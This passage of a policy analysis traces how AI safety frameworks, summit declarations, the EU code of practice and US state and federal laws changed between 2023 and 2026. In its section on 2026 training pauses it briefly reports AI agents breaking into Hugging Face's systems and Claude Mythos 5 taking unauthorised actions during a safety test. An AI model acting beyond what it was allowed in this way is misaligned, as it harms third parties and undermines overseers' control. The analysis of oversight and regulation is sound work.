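Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model able to automate top-level research and Anthropic has cut important details from the public version. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and must publish their findings. Version 3.2 (April 2026) gave the trust power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic will also pay an outside party to check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

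Some thresholds became clearer. The February 2026 text referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which readers could interpret in more than one way. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, includes a worked example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

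Between February and July, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons was widened to cover smaller catastrophes but began to require a more capable model. It first concerned potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but by July comparable damage was enough. The model previously had to give a capable team significant help, whereas it must now be able to replace experts of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

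### What the summits influenced

The summits most clearly affected whether companies had frameworks at all, since several published their first ones around the Paris deadline. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its framework six days before the Paris summit opened. Microsoft presented its first framework as part of its Seoul promise. Anthropic wrote in the October 2024 version of its policy that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul company commitments.

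There is much less evidence that summits affected what the frameworks require. No company cited a government declaration to justify any of the revisions described here. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer mentioned the Seoul commitments but referred to California's frontier AI law, SB 53. In its announcement, it also named New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. All three require or expect developers to have a framework, so by 2026 Anthropic had stronger reasons to keep one than a summit promise.

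Competition explains the companies' weaker promises more directly than governments' loss of interest does. OpenAI added its clause on rivals two months after the Paris summit, and Anthropic removed its pause commitment four days after the New Delhi summit, which could suggest that the companies were following governments. But a complete rewrite of a technical policy takes longer than four days, and Anthropic's footnote on rivals dates from October 2024, before Paris.

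The summits may still have contributed to Anthropic's decision by failing to produce the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. If those thresholds had existed, along with an agreed response, Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that a careful company would be stopping alone. This is an inference, because Anthropic complained about slow government action in general and did not mention the Seoul plan.

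### Independent ratings

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks, scoring twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified clearly which capabilities would make it pause development.

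These percentages measure how closely a document matches an ideal. They do not measure how safe a company is, because it may take precautions it has not written down or fail to follow those it has written down.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. In December 2025, its expert reviewers graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, which may influence what it chooses to measure, but its ranking is broadly consistent with other assessments in which Anthropic and OpenAI rank near the top.

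### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

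Nolan attributes both pauses to the incidents that preceded them and does not mention a framework threshold, which is supposed to make a company stop before an accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Criticism of Anthropic grew as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a statement it had organised. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". The organisers also cited the removal of the unilateral pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included Nobel and Turing laureates, Thomas Wolf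 of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views could agree that Anthropic was inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do instead.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits were great, and he thought safe development was possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He described the company's strategy as setting an example that competitors would feel pressure to follow, and denied that it meant rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI.

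In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the full passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

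News reports conflated this training delay with a separate hold on releases. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The hold on releases is close to what the Seoul commitments require when safeguards are inadequate. The training delay goes beyond what Anthropic's framework clearly required. Version 3.1 of the framework had stated that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it.

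Anthropic was therefore doing more in November than it had promised in February. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to seriously damage the company. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway.

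In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference. The estimate depends on a model of how AI research will speed up, which nobody can test yet. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

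Amodei also announced an experiment that could have a larger effect. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait recurs with every new model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the offer. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, in which case the waits would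 add up to 84 days.

Anthropic may extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Amodei wrote.

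## Safety frameworks written into law

By the time Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause, in February 2026, the largest developers were required to have a safety framework. Zhang and colleagues compare three sets of rules that call for one: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Drafters dropped some of the strictest provisions from each. California and New York lost a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the EU lost a promise to publish frameworks more or less in full. But a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine, a penalty that no summit text included.

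### A code written by independent experts

According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models above the 10²⁵ threshold for "systemic risk" to test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act.

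Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and the researcher Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, led the group on company governance. Freshfields (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

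Unlike the summit hosts, the experts published every version of their text. In the second draft, they also explained many of their changes and described the complaints that prompted them. The code is therefore the best-documented case of an expert draft becoming an official text.

### From the second draft to the final text

The table compares the December 2024 *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

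| Subject | Second draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" | Weaker |
| Protection against theft | A named security standard, RAND's level 3 | A goal that each company defines | Less specific |
| Risk levels | Comparable across companies "where possible" | Measurable, but each company sets its own | Less specific |
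| Performance indicators | Many, some with numerical targets | None | Less specific |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise | Less frequent |
| Decision to go ahead | Describe the conditions for not proceeding | "Will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | Firmer |
| Outside testers' findings | Publication after 60 days, as a suggested indicator | Companies may normally delay publication by at most 30 business days | Firmer |

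The change on publication matters most to outsiders. At Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks. Under the final code, they need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, so journalists and researchers lost some access. However, companies must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework, and every update, within five business days of approving it. This is more access than any government had under the Seoul commitments.

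In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies promised to meet "at least" RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders from stealing a model. The last round of drafting removed that level from the commitment. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the final text has an appendix of security measures, and a company that departs from one must reach the same objective in another way.

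The comparable risk levels in the drafts were the closest equivalent to the thresholds that ministers at Seoul had planned to look for. Companies would have defined unacceptable risk on a common scale where possible, following guidance from the AI Office. The experts' final text lets each company define and justify its own levels, so thresholds may differ between developers, as they could after the summits.

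The loss of the performance indicators matters less. One set a target for companies to monitor 75% of the most serious risks in at least three ways after release. Others could be met through paperwork alone, such as a target that the framework contain procedures for 100% of the relevant commitments.

The text on whether to go ahead with a model became stronger. In the third draft, companies only agreed that their risk assessment would "inform" the decision. The final version allows them to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin included. Companies still make this judgement themselves, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but they now have to send a detailed justification to a regulator, the AI Office.

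In the final code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues also define "appropriate", a word that weakened several summit texts, as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company therefore cannot simply decide that no measure is suitable, though it can still argue about which ones are.

Protection for whistleblowers, by contrast, became weaker. In the third draft, companies promised not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office. In the final text, not retaliating is one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The EU's general law on whistleblowing still applies, but the chairs warned of gaps in the legal protection and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also said that the chapter had required "difficult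 trade-offs".

### What companies, lawmakers and campaigners wanted

The explanations in the second draft mostly refer to "providers", "respondents" and "stakeholders", without naming a company. But they link particular edits to particular complaints, which no public record of the summits does.

The companies that develop the models objected that publishing reports on each model was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The experts responded by letting them remove commercially sensitive details. The companies also feared that compulsory outside testing would turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime", while other participants wanted stricter testing before release. The experts limited the requirement to models that might add new risks or that a company lacked the expertise to assess, and made clear that companies did not have to follow the testers' recommendations. In the third draft, however,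 they required outside assessment unless a company could show that its model was sufficiently safe.

The second draft also loosened the duty to notify the regulator early. The Decoder reported that under the first draft, developers would have notified the EU two weeks before they began training a very large model. The second draft gave them until two weeks after they estimated that a training run would pass the legal threshold, and let them skip the notice if they had strong reason to believe they would not offer the model in the EU.

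It is harder to tell what governments asked for, because the published explanations do not link the drafters' meetings with member state representatives to specific edits. Members of the European Parliament were more open about their views. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a letter from a group including Axel Voss, a German member, who thought the final code narrowed the scope of the Act. The group also complained that the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant late changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full text. CCIA Europe, an industry association, made the opposite objection, that the code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

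In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute called the code a "crucial mechanism" and asked that it reflect the interests of people who use AI or are subject to it. One risk to those people, large-scale illegal discrimination, was in the second draft's main list of systemic risks but is not among the four that Zhang and colleagues list for the final code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these correspond to dangers that governments had named at Bletchley or Seoul and left out of the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

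### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories are therefore bound by the safety chapter, but none of the three Chinese signatories is on the list. Meta refused to sign, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. It is still subject to the AI Act and has to persuade the AI Office by some other route that it complies.

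Many of the 21 are small firms that the safety chapter may never cover. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only five to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

The rules on these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

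These powers are of little use without staff who can judge a developer's evidence. In July 2025 the chairs asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They compared the AI Office's recruitment unfavourably with that of the British AI Security Institute, which pays more for technical talent, hires faster and "does not even have regulation to enforce".

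### California's two attempts

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

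Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. Both are reasonable criticisms of a threshold based on cost and computing power, but weaker criticisms of the bill's duties, which lawmakers could have kept with a different threshold.

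Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, favoured transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. Wiener used much of this in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the first US state law aimed at frontier model developers.

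SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model passes their thresholds. The dangers in the law include cyberattacks, models that evade their developer's control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The Seoul ministers had called similar dangers "severe" without specifying how much harm that meant.

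The law also fills a gap in the Seoul commitments, in which companies did not define "deploy". Stelling and colleagues point out that a framework under SB 53 must cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

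California's lawmakers dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits. An intermediate version of SB 53 would have restored the audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before the final vote. The expert report had recommended outside assessment, so removing the audits made the law weaker than the experts' advice. The experts had not proposed a ban, so dropping it did not depart from their recommendations.

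### New York's bill before and after the governor

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, that version would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments with its sponsors, and the amended text closely follows SB 53.

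| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, in more detail |
| Unreasonably risky models | Deployment forbidden | No ban |
| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
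| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Governor Hochul's part in this is clearer than any government's part in the summit edits, because the legislature's text and the amended text are both public. She presented the result as a shared standard with California. Two similar laws are easier for companies to follow than two different ones, and the new office gives New York permanent staff for the task. But New York could have shared a reporting format with California and still kept its ban and higher fines. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

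Both legislatures were ready to forbid some releases, but neither governor was. The duty to publish and follow a framework survived in both states, and the leading companies had already accepted that duty in some form.

### What happens if a company ignores its framework

Larkspur, the invented developer from the Seoul example, illustrates what the laws add. Suppose it has annual revenue of $10 billion, is large enough for SB 53 to apply and has signed the EU code. In its framework, it promises to repeat the biological weapons exercise after every major update. In September 2026 it retrains its model, skips the exercise to save a month and releases the update in California and the EU. It still states on its website that it follows its framework.

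| Question | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has Larkspur broken? | A promise | A legal duty to follow its framework | Probably the duty to assess systemic risks |
| Who might notice? | A journalist or a former employee | An employee with legal protection | The AI Office, when it reads Larkspur's report |
| What is the largest fine? | None | $1 million per violation | $300 million, or 3% of revenue |
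| Can anyone withdraw the model? | No | Not under this law | The Commission |

Under the Seoul commitments, Larkspur risks only embarrassment, and only if someone finds out.

Under SB 53, skipping the test is a violation whether or not the model harms anyone. The statement on the website may be a second violation, because the law also forbids materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. An employee responsible for assessing such risks could report Larkspur to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully punish them for it. But a $1 million fine is about an hour's revenue for Larkspur, and a month's head start could easily be worth more, so the bad publicity of a lawsuit would probably deter it more than the fine.

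The EU rules make the omission harder to hide. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that could undermine its safety case, it must finish a new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. The report contains the results of all relevant tests and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so Larkspur would have to leave a visible gap or invent evidence for a regulator. Larkspur must also review each year whether it has followed its framework, and record any lapses. Breaking the code is not automatically an offence, so the Commission would still have to show that Larkspur had broken the AI Act.

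### Rules that companies write for themselves

Critics can fairly object that these laws mostly compel a company to follow rules it wrote and can rewrite. If Larkspur wants to drop the exercise next year, SB 53 lets it, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Larkspur could also have avoided the problem by promising to repeat the exercise "where appropriate". Hedges like this are already common in the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a commitment worded this way.

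The laws may encourage vaguer promises, because a specific commitment now creates a legal risk that a vague one does not. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and nothing suggests that the law caused the change, but a company in its position now has another motive to promise less.

Defenders of the laws can answer that they limit what companies can write in their frameworks. In California a framework must address a list of subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use. The EU goes much further, requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework with measurable risk levels, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. Updates must keep the framework at that standard, so a company could not lawfully replace a careful procedure with a careless one just by explaining why. CSET judges that the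 safety chapter sets a minimum "far beyond current industry practices", and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that it will make frontier companies' practices safer.

The law firm Paul Weiss read the chapter as less demanding, finding that the final code had "stripped back" the detail on what a framework should contain and relied more on general principles. Both readings can be right, because how much a principle such as "state-of-the-art" requires depends on whether the AI Office has the expertise and confidence to insist on it.

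The objection therefore applies more strongly to the American laws than to the EU's. But even SB 53 bars large developers from going without a framework or secretly departing from the one they have, both of which the Seoul signatories could still do.

### Enforcement so far

There is little public evidence so far of the laws' effects. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect companies' practices or actual risks. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and New York's law is not yet in force.

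One early dispute shows how hard SB 53 could be to enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog that had earlier graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group alleged that it had left out safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. The Midas Project could not bring a case itself, because only the attorney general can. But the dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework, as critics of such laws would have predicted. The same dispute would have had no legal consequences under the Seoul commitments.

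### Britain's promise

The UK started the summits and helped secure the company commitments, but it has been slower to legislate. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would turn the companies' voluntary agreements into legal duties.

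The bill did not appear on that schedule. Ministers postponed it in 2025 and spoke of a broader AI law that would also cover copyright. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2025 that the government had not yet kept its promise, and proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development.

Part of the difficulty is that Britain, as Ritchie and colleagues observe, lacks the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over the industry. A company might delay a product in Britain to avoid a strict rule, but would find it harder to give up the whole EU market. This helps explain Britain's caution, but a law making the Seoul commitments binding would have required little of companies that were already keeping them.

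### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues explain that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

Several 2026 bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) traces the idea from a voluntary licence proposed in Ohio in December 2025 to a federal discussion draft in June 2026. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an outside assessment every six months to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. California's lawmakers had twice dropped this kind of outside check.

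By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main feature | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator and evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
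| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The MONITOR Act would explicitly create a system of approval before release, which European providers had feared the code might become. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

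In the November essay announcing Anthropic's training delay, Dario Amodei outlined measures that overlap with these proposals. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The criticism has some merit for compulsory assessments and resident evaluators, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford more easily than a new competitor. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly burden whichever company had the strongest model. The plan would also let the government make Anthropic stop when its competitors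 do not, which Anthropic's own framework no longer requires.

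## Why the texts changed: explanations tested against the cases

Legislators and the drafters of the EU code published successive versions of their texts, so readers can often trace who changed what and why. For the summit texts, readers mostly have to infer the causes from the pattern of changes. The table applies the same six questions to the five main texts.

| Question | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Seoul companies, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
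|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hazard? | Misuse and "issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | "Severe risks", undefined | Risks to "information integrity" | "Potential security aspects" |
| How grave? | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe" | "Severe", "intolerable" | No indication | No indication |
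| Who must act? | Governments, through their own policies | Governments, with companies and others | Each company | The signatories | Industry, voluntarily |
| How strong is the verb? | "Resolve" | "Plan" | "Will"; "commit" for stopping | "Will keep addressing" | "Recognize", "take note" |
| What triggers action? | Nothing | A threshold still to be found, with no response attached | A model reaching the company's own threshold | Nothing | Nothing |
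| By when? | No date | Paris summit, as an ambition | Paris summit, for the framework | No date | No date |

The texts mostly became more specific from Bletchley to Seoul. At Seoul, ministers named the capabilities that worried them and set a target date, although they dropped the word "catastrophic" and chose a weaker verb. Nearly all of this detail disappeared between May 2024 and the Paris draft of 30 January 2025. A good explanation has to account for why ministers added the detail as well as why it was later removed.

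### Why consensus favours weak texts

Political scientists have long argued that the most reluctant government determines how ambitious an agreement is. Arild Underdal developed this argument, which became known as the "law of the least ambitious program", in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote his conclusion that collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The argument assumes that every affected government must consent, and that each weighs the consequences of each option and cares only about its own gains.

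Underdal allowed for exceptions. Supporters can win over a reluctant government with arguments, pressure or side-payments (benefits in another area). In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties have a real veto, because the other governments can go ahead without one they do not need. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force without the United States.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures the depth of an agreement by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. It warns against judging treaties by how well governments keep them, because governments can choose promises that they will have no trouble keeping. Even perfect compliance with the New Delhi declaration would therefore be very weak evidence that it changed what governments did.

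Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement, because governments gain more by cheating on them. In one illustration, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and each punishes cheating by raising its own tariffs again. A 5% reduction holds if the punishment lasts for two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. Governments that break a summit promise face only embarrassment, so by this reasoning they will agree only to promises that require them to give up little.

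One remedy Downs and colleagues considered was to admit only governments that would rarely need to break the rules, so that the group could set and enforce a higher standard. In 1996 they were unsure whether deeper cooperation comes at the expense of wider membership ("We do not know"). Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, they argued more firmly that groups that start small tend to cooperate more deeply than those that start large.

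Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this trade-off arises only when every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven countries, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single limit. The sixth country, in the middle, gets the limit it prefers. If only the first five belong, the third country gets its preferred limit, which is stricter. But if each member can have its own limit, as under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, admitting a reluctant country does not loosen the other members' limits.

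All signatories to a declaration agree to the same text, so the trade-off should apply. The Seoul company commitments largely avoided it because each company could set its own thresholds. There is also some evidence that adding members can weaken an existing organisation. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, did less to promote trade between members as their membership grew.

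Governments sometimes choose weak forms of agreement on purpose. Legal scholars call rules "hard law" when they are binding, precise and interpreted by a court or another third party. "Soft law" relaxes at least one of these features, which makes agreement easier, protects sovereignty and lets governments learn before they bind themselves. None of the summit texts is binding, so their legal status cannot explain why Paris differs from Seoul. The two differ mainly in precision, and the Seoul ministers wrote a fairly precise text without making it binding.

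### A model with five states

A simple model helps to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the host. Suppose texts range in strength from 0 to 10, and five states, A to E, will sign texts up to strengths of 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2 respectively. If all five must sign, the strongest possible text has a strength of 2, because E refuses anything stronger. If only A, B and C must sign, the limit rises to 6.

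| Who must sign | Host wants the strongest text possible | Host wants a text of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | 2 | 1 |
| A, B, C and D | 3 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 1 |
| A and B | 8 | 1 |

An ambitious host has to choose between strength and signatures. It can triple the strength of the text by giving up D and E. A new member affects the text only if it is more reluctant than every existing member. A sixth state with a limit of 4 would change nothing in the group of five, but would lower the club's ceiling from 6 to 4.

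The right-hand column shows why membership only partly explains a text's strength. Vetoes limit how strong the text can be, but they don't ensure that it reaches that limit. A host that wants a text of strength 1 can get it with any of these groups.

*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why governments accept this. Talks among dozens of parties easily get stuck, so governments let the chair manage the agenda and write a single text for everyone to discuss. They also tell the chair privately what they could accept. The chair can use these advantages to find a compromise or favour its own interests. In the model, a host that wants a 1 has no reason to find out whether E would have accepted a 2.

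Climate talks support the idea that organisers affect the outcome. Negotiations broke down in Copenhagen in 2009, but governments reached agreement in Cancún a year later. According to *The ‘power of process’*, power and interests stayed largely the same between the two meetings, and changes in how the host and the United Nations managed the talks explain much of the difference.

The model leaves out governments that refuse a text because it is too weak. If A also rejects anything below 4, no text can satisfy all five states, and a host that wants a 1 loses A's signature. Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign in Paris fits this version of the model.

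Hovi and Sprinz point out that when existing rules stay in force until members agree to change them, the need for consent can protect strong rules as well as block them. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, for example, any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their removal. The summits also lack this protection, because each host starts with a new text. France could leave out Bletchley's warning of catastrophe without anyone's permission, as long as enough governments would still sign.

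### Wider membership

The edits to the Bletchley draft fit the bargaining theory well. The host apparently had to soften a fairly strong text to keep everyone's support.

Seoul fits this explanation less well. Twenty-five of the 27 countries behind the ministers' statement had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, yet the ministers' statement was more specific. The leaders' declaration of the previous day is harder to reconcile with the idea that small groups write strong texts, because only ten countries and the EU signed it and it is much vaguer than the ministers' statement. Leaders may have wanted a general text and left the detail to their ministers.

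China is an obvious candidate for state E, since it endorsed Bletchley but not the sharper text at Seoul. But at least one official Chinese body was willing to name the hazard. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes security requirements from a Chinese national standards committee that tell AI providers to be cautious with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The ministers at Seoul gave very similar examples. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection does not show how common such views were in China. Diplomats may also reject language that a standards committee accepts.

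The number of signatory states roughly doubled in Paris, to 57. Adding countries would have weakened what everyone could agree to only if some newcomer was more reluctant than every earlier participant, and no source identifies such a government. The United States was probably the most reluctant government in Paris, but it had been at the summits from the start and had changed its position. Nearly all the Bletchley countries also endorsed the New Delhi text, so newcomers are an equally poor explanation for that text.

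### The host's agenda

The host's priorities explain more of the pattern. Britain wanted a declaration on frontier risk at Bletchley, and it co-hosted Seoul, where ministers described that risk in more detail. France and India wanted to talk about investment, adoption and access, and the earliest publicly available drafts of their texts contained little about safety.

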